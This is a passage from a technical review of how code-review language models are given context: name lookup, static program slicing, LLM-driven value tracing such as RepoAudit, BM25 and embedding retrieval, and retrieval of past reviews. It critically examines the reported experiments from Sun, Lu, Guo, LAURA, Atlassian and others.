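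These results may also understate how much lookup can help with serious bugs. The score depends on matching human reviewers' comments, many of which are about naming, consistency and style. Similar code from the same commit helps with such comments because it shows how the author did the same thing elsewhere. It would not help with a change like the one to `discount`, where the evidence is in a caller in a file the commit didn't touch.

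The choice of Go probably has the opposite effect, since language servers resolve its names more reliably than Python's. Xu had to stop using one Python server as the source of correct answers because it missed too many references. Even in Go, a search for uses covers only one build configuration. According to Go's documentation, a search that starts in a file written for Windows never returns a use in a file written for Linux.

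### How added code can hide a fault

Adding the lookups to the enclosing function and similar code led to about ten fewer solved hunks. A change to Kiali, an open-source tool for monitoring networks of services, shows how this can happen. The change rewrote a call to trackTcpTlsSubset as route.trackTcpTlsSubset and left its arguments alone. The human reviewer noticed that one argument was "http" and should have been "tls", since the call was in the branch that handles TLS, an encryption protocol.

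The reviewer model also caught this fault when it had the enclosing function and similar code. The similar code probably helped because it contained a matching call, trackHttpSubset, with the argument "http", which made the same argument look out of place in a TLS branch. When the context builder added definitions and uses, the model stopped reporting the fault, even though the matching call was still in the prompt.

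In a case from Please, a build tool, adding similar code made the reviewer model's comment vaguer. The human reviewer wanted a name tag on a field called EntryPoints. Given the enclosing function and the looked-up code, the model proposed the exact name, "entry_points", apparently because the uses showed how other code read the field. When the builder also added similar code, the model said only that the field should have a name tag, and CodeReviewer could not turn that into the right edit. So either looked-up code or similar code can distract the model. In both cases, the model had the evidence it needed but used it less well when given more context.

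The size and choice of the similar blocks also mattered. The model solved 345.0 hunks with blocks of about 20 lines, but only 338.7 with blocks of about 50 lines, even though these supplied nearly twice as much text. With blocks of about 10 lines it solved 336.3, perhaps because they cut useful patterns into pieces. Raising the minimum similarity score should have removed the least relevant code, but it also lowered the result, so moderately relevant code was still worth keeping here.

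### Pooling comments from runs with and without context

Since context can make a reviewer model overlook faults that it would otherwise report, Sun and colleagues ran the review with and without it and pooled the comments. In their example from Dolt, a database with version control, the human reviewer wanted a test to keep checking for an error. The model ranked that issue first without context, but when given the enclosing function and similar code, it wrote four comments that only justified the new code.

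Part of the resulting rise to 28.00 percent, or 402.7 hunks, comes from having two attempts. Two pooled runs without context solved 353 hunks, which is the fairest comparison. The difference of about 50 hunks, or 3.5 points, is the study's best evidence that context supplies something that repeated attempts don't. This evidence applies only to the enclosing function and similar code, because Sun and colleagues did not repeat the comparison with looked-up definitions and uses.

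The pooled lists averaged 7.2 comments per hunk, too many for a programmer to read. To shorten them, Sun and colleagues ran each comment through CodeReviewer and dropped any that produced no edit or the same edit as a comment higher in the list. This cut the average to 3.4, and the number of solved hunks stayed at 402.7.

The filter could hardly have lowered that number, because CodeReviewer also did the scoring. Any comment that led to the human revision must have produced an edit, so the filter would remove it only if an earlier comment had led to the same revision. The shorter list is convenient, but the test can't show whether the filter discards good comments that CodeReviewer was too weak to carry out. For instance, a correct warning that a change might cause a race between two processes may not give a small model enough information to write a fix.

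Sorting by the apparent quality of the comments worked less well. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) proposed in *DeepCRCEval* having a language model score comments on qualities such as readability and relevance, though a clear, specific comment can still be about something unimportant. When Sun and colleagues used that method to reorder the pooled lists, the first comment solved 18.03 percent of hunks, down from 18.96 percent in the original order.

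Even when given the human reviewers' comments, CodeReviewer reproduced the human revision for only 36.09 percent of hunks. Much of the shortfall must come from the model, but some of it comes from the comments. In *DeepCRCEval*, Lu and colleagues found that only 39 percent of a sample of 100 comments from the CodeReviewer dataset concerned defects or code improvements. The rest included questions, social remarks and plans for later work. *Code Review Automation* (2024) reports that about a quarter of the examples inspected in datasets collected automatically from GitHub were noise.

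Some human comments also depend on information that no definition or caller contains, so a reviewer model could not write them even with a perfect code graph. *Rethinking Training Data for Generating Code Review Comments* (2026) describes comments that refer to other changes or to earlier remarks in the same review.

A reviewer model could in principle exceed the human figure of 36.09 percent by making more guesses, without reviewing code any better than the humans did. Each human comment had one chance to produce the right edit, while the pooled lists had about seven.

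## Following values through the code with program slices

For the discount change, looking up every name on the changed line finds load_rate but not checkout.py. A context builder can instead follow the value, collecting the statements that help produce it and those that later use it. The result is a program slice, a concept that the computer scientist Mark Weiser introduced around 1980.

### Backward and forward slices

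A slice starts from a variable at a particular statement. The backward slice contains every statement that can affect the variable's value there, and the forward slice contains every statement that the value can affect. A reviewer can use the backward slice to judge whether a new value is right and the forward slice to see what it might break.

One statement can affect another through data, by setting a value that the second uses before anything overwrites it, or through control, by determining whether the second runs. If the line "if total > 0:" guarded the call to charge in checkout.py, a backward slice from the call would include that line, although it sets no value.

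A slice within one function stops at that function's boundaries. A slice across functions follows arguments into the callee and return values back to the caller, so it has to track which call it came through. For example, if the checkout and an admin page both call a function that rounds prices, a value passed in from the checkout can return only to the checkout. A slicer that doesn't track calls would follow the value back to both callers and add code from the admin page to the slice.

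The slices described so far are static, which means they allow for every possible input. A dynamic slice covers a single run, so it is usually smaller, but it requires running the program. *CausalRepair* (2026) describes a bug-fixing system that uses dynamic slices of the source code to isolate the cause of a test failure. A reviewer usually has no failing test, so static slices are the more natural choice for code review.

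### Running the algorithm on the discount change

A slicer can compute a forward slice with a worklist, a list of statements that it still has to process:

1. Put the changed statement on the worklist.
2. Take a statement off the worklist and add it to the slice.
3. Find the statements that use the value it sets. If it is a condition, also find the statements it controls.
4. If the value leaves the function in a return statement, find the calls that receive it. If it leaves as an argument, find the places where the callee uses it.
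5. Put every statement found on the worklist, unless it is already there or in the slice.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the worklist is empty.

Because of step 5, the slicer processes each statement only once, so it stops even if the code contains loops or functions that call themselves. On the discount change it runs as follows:

| Statement taken off the worklist | Where its value goes | Statements added |
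|---|---|---|
| return load_rate(user) | To the callers of discount | total = price * (1 - discount(user)) |
| total = price * (1 - discount(user)) | Into total | charge(total) |
| charge(total) | Into charge, as an argument | Any statements in charge that use the amount |

The forward slice reaches the subtraction in checkout.py, which the name lookups missed. It also continues into charge, so the reviewer can see whether that function rejects a negative amount.

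To build a backward slice, the slicer runs the same steps in the opposite direction. From "return load_rate(user)" it moves to the line in rates.py that reads a field named percent from the database. It has to stop there because the code that stored the number may belong to another program.

Slicing does not solve the problem of ranking, because the forward slice includes lines from every caller that uses the changed value.

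### An industrial test of four kinds of context

The main test of slicing in code review comes from Lu and colleagues, who built a review system for C++ at a video company with nearly 400 million daily users. They compared four inputs:

- **Original diff:** the changed lines.
- **Parent function:** the smallest function that contains the changes.
- **Left flow:** the changed lines, plus a backward trace of each variable that they assign to, taking in the control structures around it. The name refers to the left-hand side of an assignment.
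- **Full flow:** everything in left flow, plus a forward trace of the values that the changed lines read, and the signatures of the functions that they call.

The study's text describes the first input as the plain diff, but its pseudocode also adds statements that the changed lines directly depend on. The baseline may therefore have included a little context beyond the diff.

As Lu and colleagues describe them, none of the four inputs follows a return value into a caller. On the discount change, left flow would add nothing, because the changed line doesn't assign to a variable. Full flow would add the signature of load_rate, which doesn't contain the 15. The study therefore tests slices taken mostly within one function and can't show how much a slice reaching checkout.py would help.

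The test set contained 45 pull requests from four repositories, and each pull request had introduced a costly fault. Lu and colleagues class 31 of the faults as security errors (such as reading past the end of an array), 12 as logic errors and 2 as performance problems. The average pull request changed 8 C++ files and added 417 lines, so the system had to find one serious fault in a large amount of ordinary code.

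Lu and colleagues used three measures, all on a scale from 0 to 100. Key bug inclusion (KBI) is a form of recall:

KBI = 100 × recorded faults found / all recorded faults

The false alarm rate (FAR) is the share of comments that don't concern the recorded fault. They calculate it for each pull request and take the average:

FAR = average of (100 × unrelated comments / all comments)

The combined score, which they call the comprehensive performance index (CPI), is the harmonic mean of KBI and 100 − FAR, much like F1:

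CPI = 2 × KBI × (100 − FAR) / (KBI + 100 − FAR)

The false alarm rate can overstate the system's mistakes, because a comment about a real but unrecorded bug counts as a false alarm. The rate also appears to be lower when the system doesn't comment. With one small model, the system found only one fault in the 45 pull requests, yet its false alarm rate was just 37 percent, which is possible only if pull requests without comments count as having no false alarms.

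In the full system, three copies of the reviewer model read the code and each keeps its five most serious comments. Another step merges the lists and drops any comment that only one copy made. A validator, which is also a language model, then checks the remaining comments against the code. These are the results with Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model tested:

| Input | KBI, one reviewer, unfiltered | KBI, full system | FAR, full system | CPI, full system |
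|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original diff | 23.70 | 11.11 | 90.11 | 10.46 |
| Parent function | 31.85 | 11.11 | 89.48 | 10.81 |
| Left flow | 37.04 | 20.00 | 75.37 | 22.07 |
| Full flow | 39.26 | 20.00 | 77.96 | 20.97 |

Left flow had the best combined score in the full system, 1.10 points ahead of full flow and 11.61 ahead of the diff. The system found 9 of the 45 faults with either flow, and 5 with each of the other inputs. Before any filtering, it found an average of one more fault with full flow than with left flow.

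The unfiltered figures are averages of three runs. Across those runs, the reviewer found 15 to 18 faults with left flow, 17 or 18 with full flow, and 8 to 13 with the diff. Both flows are probably better than the diff, but the test is too small to show which flow is better.

Lu and colleagues suggest that left flow did better because a shorter input distracts the model less. But the diff, which was the shortest input, did worst, and the parent function, which adds the most context according to the caption of their timing chart, was not the best. The content of the added lines therefore seems to have mattered more than their number.

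The parent function was more useful than the flows for finding logic errors. With it, the full system found 4 of the 12, compared with only 1 for each flow. For security errors, each flow led the system to 8 of the 31, and the parent function to only 1. A logic error may be easier to notice when the reviewer model can read the whole procedure in order, whereas finding an invalid pointer depends on tracing one value through the code. These counts are small, but they suggest that a context builder should supply both the function and the slice if it has room for them. Lu and colleagues also found that almost every input revealed some faults that the others missed.

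The results for the other models make the choice between the flows look less important:

| Model | KBI without validator, left flow | KBI without validator, full flow | CPI with validator, left flow | CPI with validator, full flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20.00 | 13.33 | 4.29 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2 72B | 40.00 | 42.22 | 13.87 | 12.86 |
| Command R+ 104B | 20.00 | 15.56 | 6.86 | 12.93 |
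| Mistral Large 123B | 26.67 | 28.89 | 17.41 | 18.76 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.11 | 31.11 | 22.07 | 20.97 |

With the validator, left flow scored higher on three models and full flow on two. Qwen2 found the most faults, but about nine in ten of its comments were false alarms. As a validator, the small Llama model discarded nearly every correct comment. When Lu and colleagues kept it as the reviewer but used the 405B model as the validator, left flow scored 25.37, the best overall result in the study.

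All of these models date from 2024. Every pull request in the study contained a serious fault, so the study can't show how many comments the system would make on harmless changes.

### Letting a language model trace the values

A language model can also do the tracing itself. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RepoAudit*, present a system that scans whole C and C++ repositories for three kinds of memory bug: using a null pointer, failing to free memory, and using memory after freeing it. It never gives the model the whole repository. Instead, it asks about one function at a time:

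1. Simple search patterns find the places where a dangerous value begins, such as an assignment of null.
2. The model reads the function around one of these places. It works out which pointers refer to the same object, picks the statements that pass the value on, and reports where the value goes along each possible path.
3. If the value leaves the function, the system uses a call graph to find the caller or callee that receives it, and the model reads that function next. The search covers at most four functions.
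4. If the value reaches a dangerous use, the system joins the steps into a draft bug report. For memory leaks, it drafts a report if no step on the path frees the memory.

In one real bug, a function set a pointer to null and replaced it with an object only if the flag `repeated` was true. It then returned the pointer to a caller that used it without checking for null. To catch the bug, the model had to infer that the pointer stays null when the flag is false, and the system had to use that fact when analyzing the caller.

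RepoAudit checks the model's output in two ways. A parser rejects any step in which a value would have to move from a later statement to an earlier one. The model then checks the complete path for contradictions, such as one function requiring a flag to be true and the next requiring it to be false.

On 15 projects averaging 251,000 lines, RepoAudit with Claude 3.5 Sonnet reported 40 real bugs and 11 false ones, a precision of 78.43 percent. It took 0.44 hours and cost $2.54 per project on average. It found all 21 bugs that earlier studies had reported in these projects, and 19 others. When Guo and colleagues disabled the checks, false reports rose from 11 to 38. Without the instruction to pick out the relevant statements first, RepoAudit found only 21 real bugs.

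Guo and colleagues also gave the same model all the functions on each buggy path in a single prompt, and it found 10 of the 40 bugs. The prompt always contained the right code, so retrieval can't explain the misses. The model found the rest when it traced one function at a time, with checks. Newer models probably need less help of this kind. RepoAudit also improved with them, finding 46 real bugs with 88.46 percent precision when it used DeepSeek R1.

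Guo and colleagues also report 185 new bugs in nine other projects, of which developers confirmed or fixed 174. That is strong evidence that the bugs were real. But more than 150 of them came from two projects, each with many bugs of one kind, so the total is weaker evidence of how widely the method works.

This family of tools did less well in an independent test. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran RepoAudit, four other specialised systems, two general coding agents and four traditional analysers. Of 6,442 warnings sampled from 24 open-source projects and modules, 5,896 were false, although the best tool for C and C++ had a false discovery rate of only 9.09 percent. They traced 861 of the false warnings to context cut short between functions. Another 3,734 came from tools misjudging the role of a point in the program, which longer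 slices would not necessarily fix.

The general agents found the largest share of the 265 known vulnerabilities, more than the systems designed for tracing. Costs were also well above the average Guo and colleagues reported, reaching $1,247.66 for one project with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They had warned that RepoAudit becomes expensive when a repository contains many starting points.

A reviewer of one pull request can begin at the changed lines, so it has far fewer starting points. But RepoAudit also requires advance knowledge of which values and uses are dangerous. No standard pattern identifies 15 as a bad discount, so a version for code review would have to ask the model at each step whether the receiving code still makes sense.

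### Who should trace and who should check

Language models make mistakes even when they only have to copy out a slice. *Static Program Slicing Using Language Models With Dataflow-Aware Pretraining and Constrained Decoding* (2026) shows a model keeping two assignments that had no effect on the chosen variable, and in another case inventing a statement. A program can catch invented statements by comparing the slice with the file. Wrong dependencies are harder to catch because every line in the slice does appear in the file. *SLICEMATE* (2025) uses several agents, one of which verifies the slice. On 2,200 Java and Python slices, it improved accuracy by an average of 15.2 percent over earlier tools.

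Several systems from 2026 use a separate check, rather than the model's judgement, to decide whether a suspected bug is real. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026), the model writes the code needed to analyse the suspected bug, and Eva, a conventional analyser, determines whether it is real. The system also checks that Eva reached each point on the suspected path, since badly written setup code could hide a bug. *FM-Agent* (2026) describes a more direct check. A model writes a test case for each suspected bug, and the system reports only the bugs it can trigger.

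The reverse arrangement also works, where a conventional analyser raises the warnings and a language model filters them. In an industrial test reported in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), the best such method removed 94 to 98 percent of the false warnings while keeping recall high. A team that already runs a static analyser could start with this arrangement at little risk, though the filter can't recover bugs the analyser missed.

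*DREA* (2026) gives the model more freedom. An agent first identifies a possible problem in a function, then searches the repository for the data flows and checks that would confirm or refute it.

### Slices compared with whole callers and callees

A call-graph neighbour is a whole function. If the checkout code were part of a 200-line function, a context builder that fetched callers would include all 200 lines, while the forward slice would include only the calculation and the charge. *CausalRepair* reports that a vulnerability detector named LLMxCPG removed over 90 percent of the code by using slices of code property graphs.

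The extra precision requires a much more detailed graph. In one project of about 41,000 lines, Guo and colleagues counted 6,196 edges in the call graph and 360,096 in the data-dependency graph. In another, with 71,000 lines, the data-dependency graph had more than one million edges. A context builder can limit the work by tracing only from the changed lines, but it still has to determine which assignments can reach which uses.

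A slice can also remove useful evidence. Comments are not statements, so a strict slicer would drop "15 for 15 percent" and the note that a rate is a fraction from 0 to 1. It would probably also drop the definition of Rate, because a type name doesn't change the value. The reviewer model could still work out the fault from the subtraction, but with less evidence.

Leaving out checks is more serious. Suppose the checkout stops early if the customer's account is suspended. The discount doesn't affect that condition, so a forward slice from discount would omit it, and the reviewer model might wrongly warn that suspended customers can be charged. The slice alone doesn't show whether a check is missing from the program or only from the slice.

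A sensible compromise is to use the slice to choose the important lines, then print them with their comments, the conditions around them and a mark wherever code is omitted. Short functions can be included whole. Lu and colleagues did not compare slices with full callers or callees, so their results don't show which is better for review.

### Where the tracing breaks

**Aliasing** occurs when two names refer to the same object:

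```python
prefs = user.settings
prefs["rate"] = 15
show(user.settings["rate"])
```

The second line changes what the third line displays, but a slicer that tracks only names would miss the connection. A cautious slicer assumes that two names may refer to the same object unless it can prove otherwise, which lengthens the slice, often with irrelevant code. *APG* (2026) describes a database that lets agents query a compiler-based analysis of aliases and value flow in C and C++. The paper also warns that access to such a database doesn't ensure that a model will use the analysis correctly.

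**Global state** causes a similar problem over longer distances. If discount stored the rate in a global variable and checkout.py read it later, the value would reach checkout.py without being passed as an argument or returned. A slicer has to find every read and write of the variable in the repository. A tool like RepoAudit, which follows calls between functions, may have no call to follow.

**Concurrency** removes the fixed order of statements. If two customers' requests shared that global variable, the second could overwrite the rate after the first had set it but before the first charged its customer. A slicer that assumes one request runs at a time would leave out the second write. RepoAudit's check on statement order could also reject a real flow, because one thread can write a value late in a function while another reads it near the beginning.

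Many precise analysers need code that compiles. Guo and colleagues tried Infer, Meta's static analyser, on their 15 projects. Two would not build and Infer crashed on five more, leaving only eight. RepoAudit could handle all 15 because it works from the source text. A pull request may also fail to compile when a reviewer first sees it, because a library is missing or the change is half-finished.

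Values that cross from one programming language to another are also hard to follow, because each analyser usually handles only one of the languages. *POLYFLOW* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to suggest the hidden links between Python or Java code and C code, checks the suggestions, and then uses conventional analysis to track values across the links. The paper reports finding vulnerabilities that every tool in its comparison had missed.

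In all of these cases, a slice that ends too early looks exactly like the slice of a value that nothing else uses. A context builder can reduce this risk by labelling each place where it stopped at a limit, a database or a call it could not resolve.

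## Retrieving code by text similarity and by change history

A context builder can also find code by searching for text that resembles the change, without following any dependency. This works in any programming language, on code that doesn't compile, and on past reviews as well as source files. But the search can miss a caller that the change breaks, because the caller may look nothing like the changed code.

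### Counting shared words

BM25 is a standard formula for ranking texts by the words they share with a query. The context builder splits the repository into chunks, such as functions or blocks of 20 lines, and uses the words of the change as the query. It scores each chunk by adding up the following amount for every query word t:

IDF(t) × f × (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L / A))

Here f is the number of times t occurs in the chunk, L is the chunk's length in words, and A is the average length. IDF, or inverse document frequency, gives rare words more weight. If n of the N chunks contain t, then:

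IDF(t) = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

The constant k₁ controls how much repeated words add to the score, and b controls the penalty for long chunks. *SWE-Opt* (2026), a benchmark for making code faster, uses k₁ = 1.0 and b = 0.3, following earlier work on code retrieval.

Suppose the shop from the discount example also has this function:

```python
# tax.py
def tax(user) -> Rate:
    return load_tax(user)    # 0.2 for 20 percent
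```

The query is the new version of the discount function, without "def" and "return" and with each word counted once: discount, user, rate and load_rate. Suppose the repository has 1,000 chunks, of which 300 contain "user" (IDF 1.20), 40 contain "discount" (3.21), 40 contain "rate" (3.21) and 10 contain "load_rate" (4.56). If every chunk has average length, a query word that occurs once in a chunk adds its IDF to the chunk's score, and one that occurs twice adds 4/3 of its IDF.

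| Chunk | Query words it contains | Score |
|---|---|---|
| load_rate in rates.py | load_rate once, user twice | 4.56 + 1.60 = 6.16 |
| tax in tax.py | rate once, user twice | 3.21 + 1.60 = 4.81 |
| Calculation in checkout.py | discount once, user once | 3.21 + 1.20 = 4.41 |
| Rate in money.py | rate once | 3.21 |

The search finds load_rate easily, because the changed line names it. But it ranks tax.py above checkout.py, as it would any other function that takes a user and returns a Rate. If the prompt has room for five chunks and the shop has four such functions, the search leaves out the caller that breaks. The tax function could also make the faulty line look normal to the reviewer model, because it correctly returns its rate without dividing by 100.

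Searching for the word "discount" alone would put checkout.py above tax.py, but it would lose load_rate.

### Comparing meanings

Word matching fails when the relevant code uses different words. JetBrains' *Building a RAG Pipeline for Semantic Code Search* (2026) gives the example of an agent looking for the code that refreshes session tokens, which may not contain the word "refresh". Embedding retrieval is meant to solve this problem:

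1. The context builder splits the files into chunks, preferably at the boundaries of functions.
2. An embedding model, which is a neural network trained to place related texts close together, turns each chunk into a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers.
3. The same model turns the query into a vector.
4. The context builder returns the query's nearest neighbours, the chunks whose vectors are most similar to it.

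The usual measure is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

Suppose a toy model represents each piece of code as a vector of two numbers: (0.6, 0.8) for discount, (0.8, 0.6) for tax and (1, 0) for the checkout calculation. All three vectors have length 1, so the cosine similarity of any two is their dot product. The similarity of discount to tax is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, and its similarity to the checkout calculation is 0.6.

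A real model could easily produce the same order, because the functions discount and tax both look up a rate for a user, while the checkout code works out a total. Callers usually do a different job from the functions they call, which is why programmers separate them.

Poor chunking causes further errors. A cut in the wrong place could separate load_rate from the comment that explains its units, and a search might then return only one of the two.

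### How many dependencies similarity misses

*Do Not Treat Code as Natural Language* (2026) studied code generation, where a model writes a function that doesn't exist yet. It found that context retrieved only by BM25 or an embedding model lacked 40 to 60 percent of the dependencies the function needed. Retrieval for review should be somewhat easier because the changed lines already name the functions they call, though they don't name the functions that call the changed code.

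In *AACR-Bench*, Zhang and colleagues examined a bad review comment that a model had written with code retrieved by BM25. They blame the retrieved code, which was too irrelevant to help. They write that in such cases the model reliably catches only problems visible in the diff itself, such as spelling errors and style violations. They observed similar behaviour when retrieving code with embeddings.

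Bhaumik (2026, *Beyond Vector Similarity*) compared vector retrieval with a code graph for translating old business software into a new architecture. With the graph, the score for resolving dependencies rose from 34.8 to 65.9 percent, and the rate of invented API calls fell from 56.4 to 16.2 percent. But the model also wrote needlessly defensive code, and the score for keeping the original complexity fell from 71.6 to 46.7 percent. The graph system translated parent classes before their children and kept the whole structure in a cache, so better retrieval may not account for all the gain.

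### When similar code is what the reviewer needs

Some faults are inconsistencies between two pieces of code that do the same job. A handbook on freeCodeCamp describes a coding agent that added a delete button to a new screen. The team already had a shared function for calling the server's delete endpoint, but the agent wrote the call again inline. A week later someone changed the server's response format and updated only one of the two places.

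Neither piece of code calls the other, so an ordinary call graph has no edge between them. A similarity search could find the older function when the agent adds the duplicate, or find the forgotten copy when someone changes the format.

The discount change would also look suspicious beside a close relative:

```python
def staff_discount(user) -> Rate:
    return load_staff_rate(user) / 100
```

This function still divides by 100, which gives the reviewer model some evidence that removing the division from discount was a mistake. The shop might store staff rates differently, though, so the caller in checkout.py is still better evidence.

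### Files that change together

A project's history can reveal connections between files that appear in neither their wording nor the call graph. If 20 past commits changed discounts.py and 12 of them also changed checkout.py, a context builder can treat checkout.py as related, with a confidence of 60 percent. When a new pull request changes only discounts.py, the builder fetches checkout.py. Change history can also connect code to a settings file or a database script, which a call graph would probably leave out.

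The method has three weaknesses. A commit that reformats the whole project makes every file look related to every other, so a context builder should ignore very large commits. New files have no history. And if programmers have repeatedly forgotten to update checkout.py, the history will contain the same omission the reviewer is supposed to catch.

### Past reviews as examples

Past pull requests also contain reviewers' comments, which may explain rules that the team never documented. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that most current systems don't turn this material into knowledge that later reviews can use.

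In *LAURA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a system that retrieves similar past diffs and their reviews. They collected pull requests from 1,807 popular GitHub projects in C, C++, Java and Python. After filtering out unhelpful comments, they had 298,494 diffs with reviews, and used an embedding model to turn each diff into a vector of 256 numbers. For each new diff, LAURA adds two past diffs to the prompt with their review comments: the most similar one from the same repository and the most similar one in the same programming language, which may come from another project. If the new diff exceeds 2,048 tokens, LAURA includes only the same-language example.

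LAURA also adds the pull request's title and description, the commit message, the file path, the imports and as much of the enclosing function as fits within a length limit. The prompt contains detailed review guidelines.

The test set contained 384 diffs dated after the collection of examples ended. Four experienced developers compared the generated reviews with human ones, without knowing which system had produced each generated review. They rated a review "instrumental" if it fully matched the human one and "helpful" if it matched in part.

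| Configuration | GPT-4o, instrumental or helpful | DeepSeek-V3, instrumental or helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 30.7% | 29.2% |
| LAURA | 42.2% | 40.4% |
| LAURA without past reviews | 37.8% | 37.0% |
| LAURA without added context | 37.5% | 35.9% |
| LAURA without guidelines | 37.2% | 35.4% |

The older CodeReviewer model scored 10.2 percent on the same measure. LAURA kept most of its advantage over the plain models when Zhang and colleagues removed the past reviews. The past reviews added 4.4 points with GPT-4o and 3.4 with DeepSeek-V3, or about 17 and 13 of the 384 reviews, which was less than either of the other components added. The components also depended on one another, since without the guidelines the model sometimes commented on the example instead of the new diff.

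Raters marked about 57 percent of LAURA's reviews with GPT-4o as "uncertain" because the reviews raised points that the human reviewer had not made, and the raters couldn't tell whether those points were useful. The true share of useful reviews could therefore be higher than 42.2 percent. Every diff in the test had received a good human comment, so the results don't show how LAURA behaves when there is nothing to criticise.

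### Facts about the code or a lesson in style

A past review may help because it concerns the same problem, or just because it shows the model what a review comment looks like. In *When More Retrieval Hurts*, Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B no past review, a random one, or one to five retrieved ones. The random review is a control that helps separate the two effects. They scored the output with BLEU-4, which measures the overlap of short word sequences with the human comment.

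| Past reviews in the prompt | BLEU-4, nine languages | BLEU-4, Java only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.84 | 5.12 |
| One, chosen at random | 11.29 | 10.88 |
| One, best match | 12.32 | 12.96 |
| Three best matches | 11.76 | 11.74 |
| Five best matches | 10.81 | 10.80 |

A random review, given as an example, produced 84 percent of the gain from the best-matching review on the first data set and 73 percent on the second. Without an example, the model often described what the code did, and almost any real review was enough to show it the expected form. Five good matches did slightly worse than one random review. Meng and colleagues suggest that several reviews can give the model conflicting guidance.

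BLEU-4 rewards imitation of style, so it probably exaggerates the value of a random example. In a manual check of 100 cases from each data set, the best match raised the number of useful reviews from 12 to 45 in one set and from 15 to 55 in the other, but the raters didn't assess reviews written with a random example. The model is also small, and a stronger one can already write a review comment.

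LAURA's test had no random control either. Its gain from past reviews could come from relevant knowledge, from style, or from both.

### Atlassian's experiments with pull-request history

The best evidence from actual use comes from Atlassian's test of its own product. *Code Reviewer already knew the rules. We gave it history* describes adding past pull requests to the company's commercial reviewer. The system starts from the Jira issue (the task description) linked to a pull request, finds past issues with a similarity of at least 0.75, and retrieves their diffs and review comments.

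This strict threshold makes matches rare. Of 3,492 cases in Atlassian's offline benchmark, 2,620 had a valid Jira issue, and only 220 received any history when the system could supply past diffs, past comments or both. Allowing matches from other repositories raised that number to 245. The table gives each score without and with the added history, followed by the p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least that large if the history had no effect.

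| Measure | Same repository only | Other repositories allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.059 to 0.083 (p = 0.17) | 0.056 to 0.080 (p = 0.13) |
| Recall | 0.073 to 0.098 (p = 0.21) | 0.084 to 0.090 (p = 0.73) |
| Perfect precision | 0.014 to 0.045 (p = 0.03) | 0.020 to 0.032 (p = 0.40) |
| Perfect recall | 0.055 to 0.091 (p = 0.06) | 0.065 to 0.082 (p = 0.34) |

Only the rise in perfect precision within the same repository, from about 3 cases to 10, was statistically significant. Atlassian ran 12 such comparisons on diffs, comments and both together, so one significant result at this level could easily be due to chance.

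The company concluded that history from other repositories adds noise, because it refers to different files, classes and frameworks, and restricted the feature to the same repository. In two cases that its staff examined, history from other repositories either had no effect or made the review worse. The averages barely support this explanation, though it is plausible. Precision rose by the same amount in both columns, and the larger difference in recall could easily be due to chance. LAURA deliberately uses examples from other projects, but its test didn't separate them from examples in the same repository. It is still unclear how far review knowledge transfers between projects.

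The live results are stronger. From 5 to 12 March 2026, Atlassian ran the reviewer with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on customers' pull requests and measured the resolution rate, the share of comments that led the author to change the code.

| | Control | With past diffs and comments |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 7,777 | 875 |
| Comments per review | 2.28 | 2.11 |
| Resolution rate | 31.92% | 41.90% |

With past diffs alone, the rate was 36.86 percent. With the history, the reviewer wrote fewer comments, but authors acted on about 0.88 comments per review, up from 0.73. The reviewer also used 24 percent more input tokens, while its tool calls fell slightly, down from 40.4 to 37.2.

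The groups may not be comparable, though. A pull request could receive history only if its repository had a similar past issue with a linked pull request. Teams that keep such records may also respond to more comments. Atlassian doesn't say whether it limited the control group to pull requests that would have had a match, so some of the 10-point difference could come from differences between the teams. In an earlier trial inside the company, the rate rose from 45.9 to 59.3 percent, but only 34 reviews received any history.

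In one of the company's examples, change history helped the reviewer catch an extra "const", a keyword that marks a value as read-only, in the signature of a function in a sensor's software. A recent pull request for a neighbouring sensor had removed the same extra keyword. The reviewer flagged the line, and the author fixed it. The current code alone did not show which form the team preferred.

*We built a state-of-the-art RAG system for code review* describes how Qodo, which sells a code reviewer, removed most of its searchable index of source code. The company's tests had shown that the index no longer helped enough to justify keeping it. The reviewer now fetches code with tools, and Qodo uses retrieval mainly for past reviews and decisions. This division makes sense because an agent can find a function in the repository but not the reason a team rejected something three months ago. Qodo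 gives no figures for the comparison, and its claim of better reviews promotes the new version.

### Structure against similarity

Compare The Market, a British price-comparison company, tested the two approaches directly on code review. *Comparing Context Retrieval Approaches for AI Code Review* describes the company's internal reviewer, which raised too many false alarms because it reviewed changes in isolation. The team considered vector retrieval and the GitLab Knowledge Graph, which parses a repository with tree-sitter and can be queried for relationships such as which functions call the changed one. The team chose the graph on intuition and built a service that indexes the repository each time a pull request starts an automated check.

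The team then compared four configurations, including one with the graph and one with vector retrieval. It reports that the graph did better than vector retrieval on the measures that matter most for review quality, and that this confirmed its decision.

An in-house test like this deserves some trust, since the team knows its own code and has to use the reviewer it picks. But the team had already chosen and built the graph, so a better result for vector retrieval would have meant the work was a mistake. The team had probably put more effort into making the graph work well, and it decided which measures mattered most. The reviewer could query the graph through tools during the review, so the test isolates the value of structure only if the reviewer could use vector search in the same way. At most, the result supports using the graph on that company's code, and it is weak evidence about other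 repositories.

The graph could miss the article's own motivating example. The team writes that a deleted function may look unused unless the reviewer knows that another service calls it dynamically. A graph built by parsing one repository will often lack that call, but a plain text search across all the services might find it.

The general case for retrieving code by structure therefore rests mostly on tasks other than review. Studies of code generation and migration provide good evidence that similarity search misses dependencies, but they do not measure how many more faults a reviewer finds when it has them. In the Go experiment by Sun and colleagues, which did measure review, similar code and looked-up code scored almost the same on a metric that favours comments about consistency.

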